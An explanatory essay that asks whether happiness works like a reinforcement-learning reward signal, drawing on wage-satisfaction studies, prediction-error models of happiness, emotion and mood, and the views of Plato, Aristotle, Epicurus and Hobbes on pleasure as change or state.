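# Is happiness a reward signal, and what would that mean for human values?

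## What does it mean to call happiness a reward signal?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of computer science that studies how a machine or an animal can learn from the results of its actions. After each action the learner receives a number, called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Pleasure and pain look much like this reward, since people return to food they enjoy and avoid a stove that has burned them. The resemblance might explain why happiness comes and goes as it does, and it might affect how much weight happiness deserves in people's ideas of a good life or a good future.

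Job satisfaction fades after a pay rise, but over years rather than the month or so people often assume, and this pattern needs explaining. Diriwaechter and Shvartsman (2018), in *The anticipation and adaptation effects of intra- and interpersonal wage changes*, tracked job satisfaction before and after wage changes. Satisfaction began to rise before the money arrived and rose further when a person's increase beat the average for comparable workers, though that extra gain disappeared within two years. After four years, the main effect had shrunk but was still positive. The University of Basel's press release on the study, *Wage increases do not have a persistent effect on job satisfaction* (2018), described the effect as almost gone by then, but the abstract's phrase, "partial adaptation", is the safer reading.

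The data were almost 33,500 observations from a representative German survey, and the unhappiness that followed wage cuts was temporary too. The economists' explanation is that people judge their income against what they earned before, their reference point, and that the new salary then becomes the reference point for the next comparison. The level of the wage may also matter. In *Reference-Dependent Preferences and the Impact of Wage Increases on Job Satisfaction*, Grund and Sliwka (2007) modelled satisfaction as rising both with the wage itself and with increases in it. On their model, a worker can still be better off than before the raise once the thrill has faded.

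### Pleasure, happiness, satisfaction and values

Job satisfaction is a judgement about one part of life, so the pay study does not directly show how people felt from day to day. In everyday talk, people use "happiness" for several things, including such judgements and feelings, without distinguishing them.

Pleasure is how good an experience feels in the moment, such as tasting coffee or feeling a headache lift. Momentary happiness is the answer people give when asked how happy they are right now. A person going through a divorce may answer "not very" while enjoying their coffee. Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of their life, and a new parent can report a lot of it while getting little sleep and having little fun.

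Official statistics distinguish between some of these. The OECD (2025), an intergovernmental organisation that advises national statistics offices on measuring wellbeing, separates life evaluation, a reflective assessment of one's life, from affect, a person's feelings and emotional states, usually at a particular time. It also includes eudaimonia, the sense that one is living well and doing worthwhile things. By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries asked about life satisfaction in national household surveys, but their measures of affect still differed. Much of the large-scale evidence about happiness is therefore about people's judgements, and we can't assume it supports a theory of how pleasure works.

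Desire, the pull towards a thing, is different again. It can be strong when the enjoyment is weak, as it is for many smokers. Whether pleasure and desire can each occur without the other depends on what pleasure is, and philosophers disagree about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* divides the main accounts into phenomenal ones, which define pleasure by how an experience feels, and attitudinal ones, which define it by the person's attitude to something. The philosopher Chris Heathwood, for example, holds that a sensation is a sensory pleasure if the person who has it believes that they have it and wants to have it. If he is right, pleasure cannot occur without desire.

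One difficulty for phenomenal accounts is that lying in the sun, reading a poem and chatting with friends do not obviously share any one feeling. Defenders reply that these experiences share a quality of pleasantness on top of their other qualities, and perhaps they do. The difficulty matters for the comparison with machines because reward in reinforcement learning is by definition a single number, so anyone who equates pleasure with reward needs a common scale for experiences as different as sunbathing and reading a poem.

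Human values are what people care about, or would endorse on reflection, whether or not it gives them pleasure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, gives freedom as his example in the essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. He cares whether people became happy through their own efforts or because somebody manipulated them, even if they would never find out and would feel the same either way.

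### How a learner uses reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent is anything that learns and chooses, such as a program, a rat, or a person. At each time step t, the agent takes an action, a_t, and its surroundings produce a new situation, s_t, and a reward, r_t, which can be negative.

A sensible agent doesn't just grab the largest reward on offer now, since that may cost it more later. Its aim is the return, the sum of all future rewards, with distant ones counting for less. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

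G_t = r_(t+1) + γ r_(t+2) + γ² r_(t+3) + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes at the next step, 9 if it comes one step later, and 8.1 one step after that.

The agent can't see the future, so it estimates the return it will collect from its present situation. This estimate is written V(s_t). Researchers call it "value", but "estimated return" is clearer because "value" can also mean the things people care about. A chess move can bring no immediate reward and still raise the estimated return, because it makes a win more likely.

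At every step, the agent can compare its last estimate with what has happened since. The difference is the prediction error, δ (delta), which equals the reward received plus the discounted new estimate of return, minus the previous estimate.

δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_t) − V(s_(t−1))

A positive error means things turned out better than the agent expected, and the agent raises its estimate by some fraction of the error. A negative error lowers the estimate.

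Suppose, in the pay rise example, that a salary gives a worker a reward of 3 every month and γ is 0.9. The estimated return is 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which adds up to 30. In an ordinary month the prediction error is 3 + 0.9 × 30 − 30, which is zero. Then the manager announces a rise that will bring the monthly reward to 4, starting next month. The estimated return jumps to 40, and the error that month is 3 + 0.9 × 40 − 30, or 9. When the bigger payment arrives the next month, the error is 4 + 0.9 × 40 − 40, which is zero again because the estimated return has included the rise since the announcement.

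If nobody announces the rise, the worker has to learn of it from the payments. The error on the first payday is 1. If the worker corrects the estimate by 5% of the error each month, the error takes a little over a year to halve. That looks more like the slow fade in the German survey, though these numbers are invented and others could produce almost any speed.

The reward stays at 4 and the estimated return settles at 40, both permanently higher than before, while the prediction error returns to zero. Calling happiness a reward signal is therefore incomplete without specifying which of these numbers happiness is supposed to be. In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Daswani and Leike (2015) match pleasure to reward and happiness to the prediction error, but other pairings are possible.

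Daswani and Leike also point out that adding the same constant to every reward in a task that never ends does not change the agent's problem. If the worker above gets 5 extra points every month whatever happens, every estimated return goes up by 50, but the prediction errors and the best action in each situation stay the same. Only differences between rewards matter for learning, so the zero point is arbitrary. If human pleasure were reward in this strict sense, nobody could tell from a person's choices alone whether their life felt wonderful or merely less awful than the alternatives.

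### The reward and the goal behind it

Someone has to choose the reward, and they choose it for a purpose. A programmer who wants a machine to win at chess might reward it for capturing pieces, expecting captures to lead to wins. The machine may then learn to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game.

*The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) distinguishes between objective reward, which measures what the designer wants the agent to achieve, and subjective reward, which the agent learns from. A designer can have good reason to make them differ, because the objective reward often comes rarely and long after the actions that earned it. For example, an animal could learn little from its number of surviving grandchildren alone.

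Evolution is a designer only metaphorically, since it has no intentions. Ancestors who enjoyed sweet food ate more of it, took in more energy and left more descendants, so the enjoyment spread. People now enjoy sweetness even when it comes without energy, which is why artificial sweeteners sell. A person drinking a diet cola need not care about the survival of their genes or the pleasure of sweetness. They may care about losing weight, or about a daughter's upcoming wedding.

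Dubey and colleagues treated an agent's subjective reward as a stand-in for its momentary happiness, which they admit is simplistic as an account of people. In their computer simulations, agents often collected more food when their subjective reward was something other than a plain count of food.

### An argument in three steps

These ideas combine into an argument with a large conclusion.

1. Pleasure works as a training signal.
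2. The signal reports change rather than level.
3. Human values therefore provide no fixed description of a good future.

Each step needs its own kind of evidence, and it is possible to get off at any of them.

Whether pleasure trains people is largely an experimental question. If it does, pleasure should follow good outcomes and alter later choices as reward or prediction error would, and something in the brain should behave like one of those quantities. The most telling experiments separate enjoyment from motivation. If an animal will work for something it doesn't enjoy, pleasure may not be what trains it.

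The claim about change is that pleasure depends on how the present state differs from an earlier, expected or needed one (the change view), rather than on how good the present state is (the level view). The evidence includes experiments in which people report their mood while winning and losing known sums, surveys that follow the same people for years, and ordinary experience, such as a toothache that hurts all afternoon without getting worse. How training works doesn't show which view is right, because the worker's reward of 4 was a good training signal even though it never faded. Feelings might also be relative for reasons unrelated to learning, much as eyes adjust to a dark room.

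The argument is most open to objection in its conclusion about values. Experiments can show that people's wants shift with experience, but not that a good future is whatever satisfies those wants. The argument needs an extra premise to get from pleasure to values, and hedonism is the obvious candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on hedonism distinguishes psychological hedonism, the empirical thesis that only pleasure and pain motivate people, from ethical hedonism, the thesis that only pleasure has value and only pain has disvalue. Jeremy Bentham asserted both in the first two sentences of his best-known book, but they are separate claims, because a person could be motivated by nothing except pleasure and still be wrong about what matters.

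Even ethical hedonism would not quite show that human values change. If pleasure is the only good and only improvement feels pleasant, then a good future is one that keeps improving. That standard is strange, and perhaps nothing could meet it for long, but it stays the same. Someone who values freedom for its own sake, as Yudkowsky does, can agree that the thrill of every pay rise wears off and see no reason to revise their values. Human values could also change even if both claims about pleasure are false, since people change their minds about what matters for many reasons.

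### Relative to what?

"Change" is too vague a word here, because a feeling might depend on several kinds of comparison. A new salary could please a worker because it is higher than last year's, higher than expected, or higher than a colleague's. A glass of water pleases because the body is short of water. The previous state, the expected state, other people and bodily need are four different standards, and they lead to different predictions.

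A worker might hear in January about a pay rise that starts in June. The lift in feelings should come in June if feelings follow the difference from the previous state, but in January if they follow the difference from expectation. Satisfaction in the German data was already higher a year before the rise, which favours expectation. The slow fade afterwards fits both accounts, because the old salary recedes into the past while expectations catch up with the new one. If feelings instead follow a comparison with colleagues, a rise given equally to the whole firm should produce no lift. Diriwaechter and Shvartsman found that beating one's peers added to satisfaction on top of the rise, so satisfaction seems to depend on more than one comparison.

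Dubey and colleagues allow for such mixtures. Their subjective reward is a weighted sum:

f = w₁ r + w₂ (r − Q) + w₃ (r − ρ)

Here r is the objective reward, Q is what the agent had learned to expect from that action in that situation, and ρ (rho) is an aspiration level, the standard the agent hopes to reach. People might pick up this standard from their peers, parents or culture; in the simulations the designer set it. Each weight lies between 0 and 1. If w₁ is above zero, part of the signal tracks the level of objective reward, however large the relative parts are, so the level view and the change view can each be partly right about the same creature.

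Bodily need differs from the other standards because experience does not weaken it in the same way. Dinner can please a hungry person who ate the same dinner yesterday, expected it and doesn't know what the neighbours are eating. Over a few minutes, eating is also an improvement on the previous state, so it is hard to tell whether the pleasure comes from that improvement or from meeting the need. Over weeks the two explanations are easier to separate, because hunger returns every day and the pleasure of eating returns with it. Hedonic adaptation, the fading of a feeling while its cause persists, therefore affects this kind of pleasure much less than it affects the pleasure of a salary. The formula that Dubey and colleagues use has no term for bodily need, so their results do not cover such pleasures.

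## Which part of a learning system would pleasure be?

A learning agent keeps track of several numbers, which rise and fall at different times. A theory that equates pleasure with one of them therefore predicts when good feelings should come and how long they should last.

An agent with a discount factor γ of 0.9 that gets a reward of 1 at every step estimates its return at 10. Then it learns that the reward will be 2 from the next step on. As with the announced pay rise, the prediction error is 1 + 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 9 when the news comes, and zero when the better reward arrives.

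If pleasure is the reward, news that rewards will improve should feel like nothing, and the better rewards should feel good for as long as they last. If pleasure is the prediction error, the agent should feel delight at the news and nothing when the improvement comes. Human experience seems to include both. A student may be thrilled by an email offering her the university place she wanted, and still enjoy her first week there even though she has looked forward to it all summer.

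### Reward and estimated return

Reward is the obvious match for simple bodily pleasures. It starts and stops with the sweet taste or the warm bath, and it requires no prediction about the future. Daswani and Leike also match reward to pleasure, but they deny that happiness is the same thing. In one of their examples, Alice joins the trial of a drug that gives intense pleasure with each dose but harms quality of life in the long run. She doesn't know whether she is getting the drug or a placebo. When she feels wonderful after her morning injection, she realizes she is getting the drug, so she is unhappy even though her reward is high.

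Estimated return would explain Alice's unhappiness, since her prospects have just become worse. But it is a poor match for pleasure at a moment, because a patient agent's estimate depends mostly on rewards in the distant future. With γ at 0.99, an agent that gets 1 at every step has an estimated return of 100. If it foresees one step of toothache at −5, followed by the usual rewards, its estimate just before the toothache is −5 + 99, or 94. The estimate falls by only 6%, whereas a toothache can make a person feel much worse.

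In *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (Broekens, 2018), the computer scientist Joost Broekens raises a different objection to estimated return. He compares a person who has just won their first half million with a person who has just lost half of a million. They have the same sum but feel opposite things. The sum can't explain that difference, even if, as someone who holds the level view could answer, the two may be equally comfortable a year later.

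### Happiness as prediction error

Daswani and Leike's proposal is that an agent's happiness at a given step is its prediction error:

happiness = r + γV(new) − V(old)

V(old) and V(new) are the agent's estimated returns before and after the step. The agent is happy when the result is positive and unhappy when it is negative. V is the agent's own estimate, which may be wrong, so the agent's happiness depends only on information it has.

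That was one of four properties Daswani and Leike wanted. They also wanted happiness to survive a change in the scale of the rewards, to be comparable between agents, and to match what people report. Comparison between agents fails, because little beyond the sign of the number means the same thing for different agents. If a programmer multiplies all of one agent's rewards by ten, its happiness is also multiplied by ten once it has relearned its estimates, yet it behaves as before. Daswani and Leike's check against people's reports was inconclusive.

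The definition has two parts. "Payout" is the reward received minus the reward the agent expected at that step. "Good news" is the new estimate of later rewards minus the estimate the agent had expected, and γ discounts this difference. In the announcement example, the payout is 0 and the good news is 10, which γ reduces to 9.

The parts can have opposite signs. Daswani and Leike imagine Mary, a passenger on a budget airline, who gets a free drink just before the crew announce that the engines have failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she expected a reward of 1 at each step and estimated her return at 10. The drink raises this step's reward to 2, so the payout is 1. The announcement cuts her estimate to 2, so the good news is −8. With a discount factor of 0.9, her happiness is 1 − 0.9 × 8, or −6.2.

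Payout and good news can each come from luck or from pessimism. An agent is lucky when an outcome beats the true average, and pessimistic when it expects less than that average. Suppose a fair die pays as many points as it shows, so the average is 3.5. If a player expects only 2.5 points and then rolls a six, the roll beats the player's expectation by 3.5 points, of which 2.5 come from luck and 1 from pessimism.

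A player who knows the die is fair has no pessimism left, and good and bad luck cancel on average. More generally, Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that knows its world has an expected happiness of zero. The proof takes three steps, where E is the probability-weighted average over everything that could happen next.

1. The true return expected before a step is the average of the next reward plus the discounted return from there on: V(old) = E[r + γV(new)]. This is just the definition of return, with the first reward separated from the rest.
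2. Happiness is r + γV(new) − V(old). Since V(old) doesn't depend on what happens next, average happiness is E[r + γV(new)] − V(old).
3. By step 1, the two terms are the same number, so the difference is zero.

An agent like this can still be happy or unhappy at a given step. If a coin toss decides whether each step gives a reward of 0 or 2, the estimated return is 10 and the errors are −1 and +1, in random order. But the theorem rules out being happy or unhappy on average over time, however good or bad the world is. An agent that gets 100 at every step and an agent that gets −100 both average zero. This makes the definition hard to accept as an account of pleasure and pain, because it implies that a person with chronic pain who had learned exactly how much it would hurt would be, on average, neither happy nor unhappy.

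The theorem assumes that the agent's estimate describes how the agent behaves. Some learning algorithms instead estimate the return from the best possible behaviour, even though the agent sometimes does something else. For these agents, expected happiness is zero or lower. Suppose the best action gives a reward of 2 at every step, so that the estimate is 20, and the agent takes an action that gives a reward of 1 and leaves it in the same situation. Its happiness is 1 + 18 − 20, or −1, every time it takes that action.

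An agent could in principle stay happy by expecting very little. If it keeps its estimate below the return from the worst possible rewards, every step turns out better than expected. But agents use their estimates to choose actions, and Daswani and Leike point out that this agent would not do anything sensible. Pessimism can also stop an agent from discovering anything to be happy about. In another of their examples, one action gives a reward of −1 and leads to a state that gives a reward of 2 at every step from then on. A pessimist never tries the action and stays at zero, while an optimist has one bad step and then a run of happy ones until its estimate catches up.

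In a stranger version of the case, Mary is so afraid of flying that she expected a crash all along. The engine failure hardly changes her estimate, so on this definition she is happy about the free drink while the plane goes down. Daswani and Leike use this to illustrate pessimism, but it could equally be an objection to the definition.

They set aside the question of whether anyone consciously experiences happiness in their sense. This keeps the mathematics simple, but it means their slogan, that pleasure is reward and happiness is not, only matches two words to two roles in a learning system. It leaves open whether a system with those roles feels anything.

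### Does a constant change nothing?

Daswani and Leike argue against equating happiness with reward partly because adding a constant to every reward changes neither the prediction errors nor the best actions. If happiness were reward, adding 5 to every reward would make the agent in the running example six times as happy, even though the problem had not changed in any way that mattered to the agent.

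This works for an agent that interacts with the world forever, which is the case they study. It fails if the agent can affect how long the episode lasts. Suppose an agent in a maze gets −1 at every step until it leaves, and nothing afterwards. Leaving at the next step gives a return of −1 and wandering forever gives −10, so the agent heads for the exit. Now add 2 to the reward for every step in the maze. Leaving at the next step gives 1 and wandering forever gives 10, so the agent stays. The constant reverses the best behaviour because the agent collects it more times in a longer episode.

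The extra 2 per step would do no harm if every episode had the same length, or if the agent kept receiving it at every step after leaving the maze. In the second case, leaving would give 1 + 18 = 19 and staying would give 10, so the gap would still be 9, as it was at the start. The argument therefore holds for a mortal creature only if it keeps receiving the extra reward after it dies.

People can affect how long they live, so if they learn from reward, zero has a fixed meaning on their scale. It is the reward they would get after death, when the episode has ended, so life is worth prolonging only if its rewards are above zero. In principle, choices that affect how long a life lasts could therefore show whether it felt good or merely less bad than the alternatives. Real choices would be hard to interpret, since people also stay alive for their children's sake or because they fear dying.

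Even for an agent that lives forever, the argument must also assume that two agents who face the same problem and behave the same way must be equally happy. Someone who holds the level view can reject this assumption, because one agent might enjoy every minute while the other endures it. Daswani and Leike set experience aside, so their argument doesn't rule this out.

### Joy, fear and relief

Broekens uses prediction errors to explain a wider range of emotions. On his theory, joy is a positive error and distress a negative one. Hope and fear are errors that arise while a creature imagines the future, and disappointment and relief come when events correct these imagined errors. A person watching a lottery draw feels better with each matching number because each one raises the expected reward. When the last number is wrong, the person loses all those gains at once.

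Broekens's main example is a family outing. His six-year-old son enjoys climbing on some rocks. Later the boy looks into a deep ravine while his mother holds on to him, and she is afraid. Broekens thinks the climbing was more dangerous, but only his mother was imagining a fall, and each imagined fall produced a negative error.

Experiments on gambling fit the basic idea. Mellers, Schwartz and colleagues (1997) found in *Decision Affect Theory* that people reacted more strongly to unexpected sums of money than to expected ones, and that a given sum pleased them less if they had missed a better one. A prediction error would produce both effects. If someone wins 8 on a coin toss and the other side would have paid 0, the expected payout was 4 and the error is +4. If the other side would have paid 20, the expected payout was 14 and the error is −6.

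Broekens and his colleagues also simulated an agent walking beside a slippery cliff. They defined the agent's fear as an anticipated negative error. This fear was greater when the cliff was nearer and when the agent rehearsed more possible futures, and smaller when it assumed it had more control over its actions. People's fear shows similar patterns. The simulation therefore shows that the anticipated error behaves somewhat like fear, but it doesn't show that the two are the same.

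One of his reasons for preferring the error to the reward is doubtful. He argues that natural rewards come in different kinds, such as sugar and gentle touch, while emotions share a single currency. Nobody feels "money joy" as opposed to "holiday joy". But an agent calculates its error by adding and subtracting rewards and estimates, which it can do only if they all share a single currency already.

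Broekens's theory also leaves out much of what people would call pleasure. He excludes moods, which last too long to be reactions to an event, and bodily feelings such as pain, thirst and the taste of sugar, which he classes with reward. He grants that a world full of rewards would still feel "very comfortable" after the joy had faded. If pleasure is how good an experience feels at a given moment, comfort is pleasure too. So he, like Daswani and Leike, allows for a good feeling that isn't a prediction error. He also thinks that learning programs only simulate emotions, just as a weather simulation doesn't make rain.

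### Improvement without surprise

Some psychologists think improvement itself feels good, even when it is expected. In *Velocity Relation*, Hsee and Abelson (1991) distinguished three things about an outcome that could affect satisfaction: its position (its actual level), its displacement (its distance from a reference level) and its velocity (how fast it is changing). Two students might both raise their marks from 70 to 80, one in a term and the other over three years. Their position and displacement are the same, so if the quicker student is more satisfied, velocity is the likely reason.

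Velocity seems to matter as well as level. A questionnaire study, *The Relative Weighting of Position and Velocity in Satisfaction* (1991), found that both counted, and that velocity counted for more when the researchers described an outcome in terms of change, when people controlled the outcome themselves, and when it concerned something people consume or enjoy for its own sake rather than use as a means. The last finding may bear on a theory of pleasure, but questionnaire answers about satisfaction are judgements and may not show how an improvement feels while it is happening.

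In *Control Processes and Affect*, Carver and Scheier (2012) propose that people's feelings as they pursue a goal depend on velocity, or how quickly they are closing the gap between where they are and where they want to be, compared with the speed they need or expect. Someone who is losing weight more slowly than planned can feel bad while getting closer to the goal every week. Two studies in the same tradition, reported in *Moving Beyond Discrepancies* (2009), supported the idea that satisfaction and motivation depend on both the speed of progress and the remaining gap.

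Evidence for velocity is often evidence for surprise as well. Suppose rewards rise by 1 at every step, and a simple learner corrects its expectation of the next reward by 10% of each error. Its expectation falls further behind until the error reaches 10. Each correction is then 1, which matches the rise in reward, so the error stays at 10 even though the improvement is perfectly regular. If rewards rose twice as fast, the error would settle at 20. Once the error settles, this learner's surprise is proportional to velocity.

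They differ only for an agent that expects the improvement. Suppose the earlier agent, with γ at 0.9, has always known when its reward would rise from 1 to 2. Its estimated return is 18.1 two steps before the change, 19 one step before, and 20 at the change. The prediction errors are 1 + 17.1 − 18.1, 1 + 18 − 19, and 2 + 18 − 20, so all of them are zero even though the estimate has risen and the reward has doubled. If a person in this position feels good because life is getting better, what they feel isn't prediction error. On Carver and Scheier's version, the feeling would depend on whether the improvement was fast enough for them.

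### Mood as an average of surprises

A prediction error lasts for one step, whereas a good mood can last all day. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, propose that mood sums up recent surprises and so tracks whether things in general are getting better or worse. The equations, which *Navigating Uncertainty* sets out, are simple. After each outcome, mood moves a fraction of the way towards the latest error:

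new mood = old mood + η × (error − old mood)

With η (eta) at 0.1, three surprises of 1 in a row raise mood from 0 to 0.1, then 0.19, then about 0.27. When the surprises stop, mood loses a tenth of its current value at each step and halves in about seven steps. The full model keeps mood between −1 and 1.

Eldar and colleagues explain why an animal would need such an average with the example of one that feeds on fruit trees. After good rain, every tree in the area bears more fruit. An animal that learned about each tree separately would have to discover this at every tree. If a few pleasant surprises put the animal in a good mood, and the mood makes the next fruit seem better than it is, its expectations catch up with the larger crop sooner. The equations multiply the reward by a constant raised to the power of the mood. If the constant is 1.5 and mood is 0.5, a reward of 10 counts as about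 12.2. At a mood of −0.5, the same reward counts as about 8.2.

This bias has some experimental support. Eldar and colleagues describe a study in which people played one set of slot machines, won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, and then played a second set with similar odds. Later they chose between machines from the two sets. People who had won on the wheel preferred the second set, which they had played in a better mood, and people who had lost preferred the first. But the participants, 28 in each group, had described themselves as emotionally unstable, so it is uncertain how far the result extends to other people.

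On this account, a mood is useful only until expectations have caught up with the change. But a good mood also makes rewards seem better than they are, which raises expectations beyond what later rewards can meet. The disappointments then bring on a bad mood, which makes rewards seem worse than they are. Eldar and colleagues suggest that this cycle might contribute to bipolar disorder, even when the person's circumstances haven't changed.

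*A model of mood as integrated advantage* (Bennett, Davidson and Niv, 2021) treats mood as an average of advantages instead of prediction errors. An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the agent typically does in that situation. If the typical choice is worth 10 and the agent takes an action worth 12, the advantage is 2. This ties mood more closely to the agent's own conduct. By the strict definition, a windfall that would have come whatever the agent did gives no action an advantage, so it shouldn't improve mood. In practice the two models differ less, because an agent can use its prediction errors to estimate advantages, and the windfall would then improve its mood anyway.

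*How mood tunes prediction* links mood to momentum in prediction rather than in reward. On this account, a good mood reflects a general expectation that one's errors in predicting the world are shrinking, and a bad mood reflects an expectation that they are growing. Someone gradually making sense of a difficult new job could therefore be in a good mood before the job had paid them anything.

The table compares the main candidates in three situations. In the steady state, the agent has always had the same good reward and expects it to continue. In the other two, the reward rises permanently from 1 to 2. With the unexpected gain, the agent has no warning but recognises at once that the rise will last, while with the expected improvement, it has known about the rise from the start.

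| If pleasure is… | Steady good state | Unexpected gain | Fully expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Good throughout | Better from arrival, and stays better | Better from arrival, and stays better |
| Estimated return | Good throughout | Jumps on arrival, and stays up | Climbs beforehand, and stays up |
| Prediction error | Neutral | One burst on arrival | Neutral |
| Rate of improvement | Neutral | One burst on arrival | One burst on arrival |
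| Mood as an average of surprises | Neutral | Rises on arrival, then fades slowly | Neutral |

Experimenters usually study unexpected gains, which are the least informative of the three cases because they should feel good under every candidate. The German pay data come closer to an expected improvement, because many workers must have known about their pay rise before they received it. Their satisfaction went up in advance, which fits an estimated return that climbs as the date gets closer. But it also fits a series of short bursts if different workers heard the news at different times, because the average over thousands of people would look just as smooth.

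## Is pleasure a change or a state?

If pleasure is a prediction error, a fully expected improvement should not feel good when it arrives. Philosophers have argued about a similar idea since the fourth century BC, when Plato described pleasure as the return of something a creature had lost. His pupil Aristotle replied that pleasure isn't a process.

Change might cause pleasure without pleasure being a change. Opening a door causes it to be open, but being open is a state that can last all day. If change only causes pleasure, the pleasure might outlast the improvement that produced it, and other things might produce pleasure too. If pleasure consists in change, it has to stop when the change stops. People cheer up when things get better, but that is consistent with both views.

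People can also take pleasure in a change. In *On Pleasures*, Olivier Massin separates what causes a pleasure from what a person takes pleasure in, and one of his examples of the latter is having improved one's German. The improvement may have taken years, and the learner can enjoy thinking about it even when their German is not improving.

### Plato on filling a lack

In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates and a young man called Protarchus discuss whether pleasure or reason does more to make a life good. Socrates describes a healthy body as a harmony. A creature feels pain when the harmony breaks up and pleasure when it returns. Hunger is a pain, and eating is a pleasure because it refills the body. Drinking when thirsty and cooling down when overheated are pleasures for the same reason. A creature whose body is neither breaking down nor recovering feels neither pleasure nor pain.

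The followers of Heraclitus would have objected that everything is always changing, so no body is ever in that neutral condition. Socrates answers that people don't notice most of what happens in their bodies, such as growth. Plato therefore narrows his claim to say that great changes cause pleasure and pain, while moderate and small ones cause neither.

It is not obvious whether Plato, in the *Philebus*, thinks restoration causes pleasure or is pleasure. In Harold Fowler's 1925 translation, pleasure "is generated" when harmony returns, but a few lines later the return "is pleasure". In Benjamin Jowett's translation, restoration is "the source of pleasure". Clerk Shaw argues in *Plato on Pleasure and Pain* that restoration is the cause, and that pleasure is the feeling of being restored, whose function is to track the return to health. If Shaw is right, Plato already thought of pleasure as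 a signal that stops once the creature has recovered.

If this account is right, the change view holds for the pleasures Plato treats as basic, with change measured against need. Other pleasures are less direct. A hungry person can enjoy looking forward to dinner, which Plato counts as a pleasure of the soul alone. Shaw calls such pleasures reflective and argues that each leads back, sometimes through several steps, to a pleasure of restoration. For example, someone might enjoy the prospect of wealth because of the dinners it will buy.

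Pleasure doesn't have to follow pain, either. Plato lists some pure pleasures, including those of beautiful colours, geometrical shapes, single clear notes, most smells, and learning. He holds that in these cases the lack is "unfelt and painless" while the satisfaction is felt. That keeps pure pleasures within the restoration account, but it makes the account hard to test, because a defender can suppose an unfelt lack behind any pleasure.

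### When relief passes for pleasure

In the *Republic*, Plato also warns that people who go from pain to a neutral calm mistake the calm for pleasure. He compares them to someone carried from the bottom of a place to the middle, who looks down at where he started and, having never seen the top, concludes that he has reached it.

Suppose severe pain is at −10, calm at 0 and real pleasure at 10. Going from severe pain to calm is a rise of 10, and so is going from calm to real pleasure. A person who judges only by the size of the rise can't tell the two changes apart.

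The *Philebus* adds that pain makes real pleasures look bigger, much as distance makes objects look smaller. People with a fever get more pleasure from a drink than healthy people do, because they are thirstier. Shaw compares a pleasure magnified by pain to a colour that looks brighter against a contrasting background. He compares the "pleasure" of mere relief to an afterimage, since nothing is left once the illusion ends.

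If pleasure is how good an experience feels at the time, relief that feels good is a pleasure. It would be odd to tell someone whose headache has just lifted that they only seem to be enjoying the relief. Plato has a stronger case about what relief is evidence of, because it shows that things are better than they were but not that they are good. But he can call the contrast with what came before a distortion only if the pleasure has a true size apart from that contrast. So although he thinks pleasures arise from change, he judges their accuracy by a standard that isn't change.

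### Aristotle's reply

Aristotle's main argument, in Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, is that pleasure can't be a process because, like seeing, it is whole at every moment. Building a temple is a process. It takes time and has a goal, and it is incomplete until the builders finish. Laying the stones and carving the columns are only parts of it. But someone who looks at a hill for a second has already seen it, and looking for longer doesn't complete anything.

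Aristotle's second argument is that every process can go quickly or slowly, but a person cannot be pleased quickly, only become pleased quickly. He also argues that if pleasure were the refilling of the body, it would be the body that feels pleasure, which he thinks is wrong. A person can be pleased while the refilling takes place, just as a patient can be in pain during an operation, but the pain is not the operation. This is close to separating what causes a pleasure from what the pleasure consists in.

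These arguments work against the idea that pleasure is a process with an end, like recovering from an illness, but not against the idea that it is a rate. Speed is a rate of change, yet a car has a speed at every moment of its journey, and it doesn't have that speed quickly or slowly. If pleasure were like a speed, it would also be complete at every moment. Aristotle's objections therefore don't apply to the velocity theories or the prediction error theory, in which pleasure is something like a speed.

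His counterexamples are stronger. The pleasures of learning, smells, sights, sounds, memory and hope often follow no lack, so there is nothing for them to refill. Plato's idea that some lacks are unfelt is an answer to this, but a defender would have to identify what a person lacked before enjoying the smell of a rose.

Aristotle may also have misread one of the arguments he was criticizing, Socrates' claim late in the *Philebus* that pleasure is always a "becoming" and never a "being". Protarchus gives the example of shipbuilding, which happens for the sake of ships, and Aristotle seems to have understood becoming as that kind of process. Carpenter (2011), in *Pleasure as Genesis in Plato's Philebus*, argues that Socrates means dependence instead. A lump of metal is a hammer, and a good or bad one, only because somebody needs to hammer things. Socrates' own example of a lover and a beloved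 fits this reading better, since a lover doesn't turn into the beloved.

On Carpenter's reading of the *Philebus*, calling pleasure a becoming doesn't by itself make it a change. But Socrates soon returns to the idea of pleasure as restoration, making fun of people who enjoy relieving hunger and thirst so much that they wouldn't want to live without being hungry and thirsty. The text seems to contain both ideas.

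In Aristotle's own account, pleasure completes an activity that is going well, as the bloom of youth completes people in their prime. As long as the senses or the mind are in good condition and have a good object, there will be pleasure, whatever came before. This contradicts the view that pleasure is a change, but Aristotle then has to explain why nobody is pleased all the time. He answers that people get tired. A new thing holds their attention at first, then their attention relaxes and the pleasure fades.

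That explanation of fading involves no comparison with the past or with expectation, and it could be tested. If a person starts paying close attention again to a view they have seen every day for years, the pleasure should come back, even though the view hasn't improved and they knew exactly what it looked like.

### Epicurus, Hobbes and satisfied people

Epicurus, who founded his school in Athens about forty years after Plato's death, denied that there is a neutral state between pleasure and pain. He distinguished pleasures that involve movement, such as drinking when thirsty, from static pleasures, such as no longer being thirsty. For him, the best static pleasures were freedom from bodily pain and worry. He thought that once the pain of lacking something is gone, bodily pleasure can vary but can't increase. On this view, pleasure is a level with an upper limit and doesn't have to involve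 change.

The Cyrenaics, a rival school to Epicurus's, thought pleasure was a gentle movement and objected that a life without pain is like being asleep. Epicurus can answer that a sleeper doesn't notice being free from pain, whereas a healthy person who is awake and unafraid does. But then the state is good because of how the person feels while free from pain, rather than because pain is absent, and Plato would say that they feel nothing. The disagreement is partly about what people experience, so defining pleasure won't settle it.

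Thomas Hobbes took the opposite side from Epicurus in *Leviathan* (1651). He described happiness, which he called felicity, as "a continual progress of the desire, from one object to another", and denied that it is "the repose of a mind satisfied". In his view, people use each thing they get to pursue the next. His reason was that a person whose desires had ended could no more live than one whose senses and imagination had stopped.

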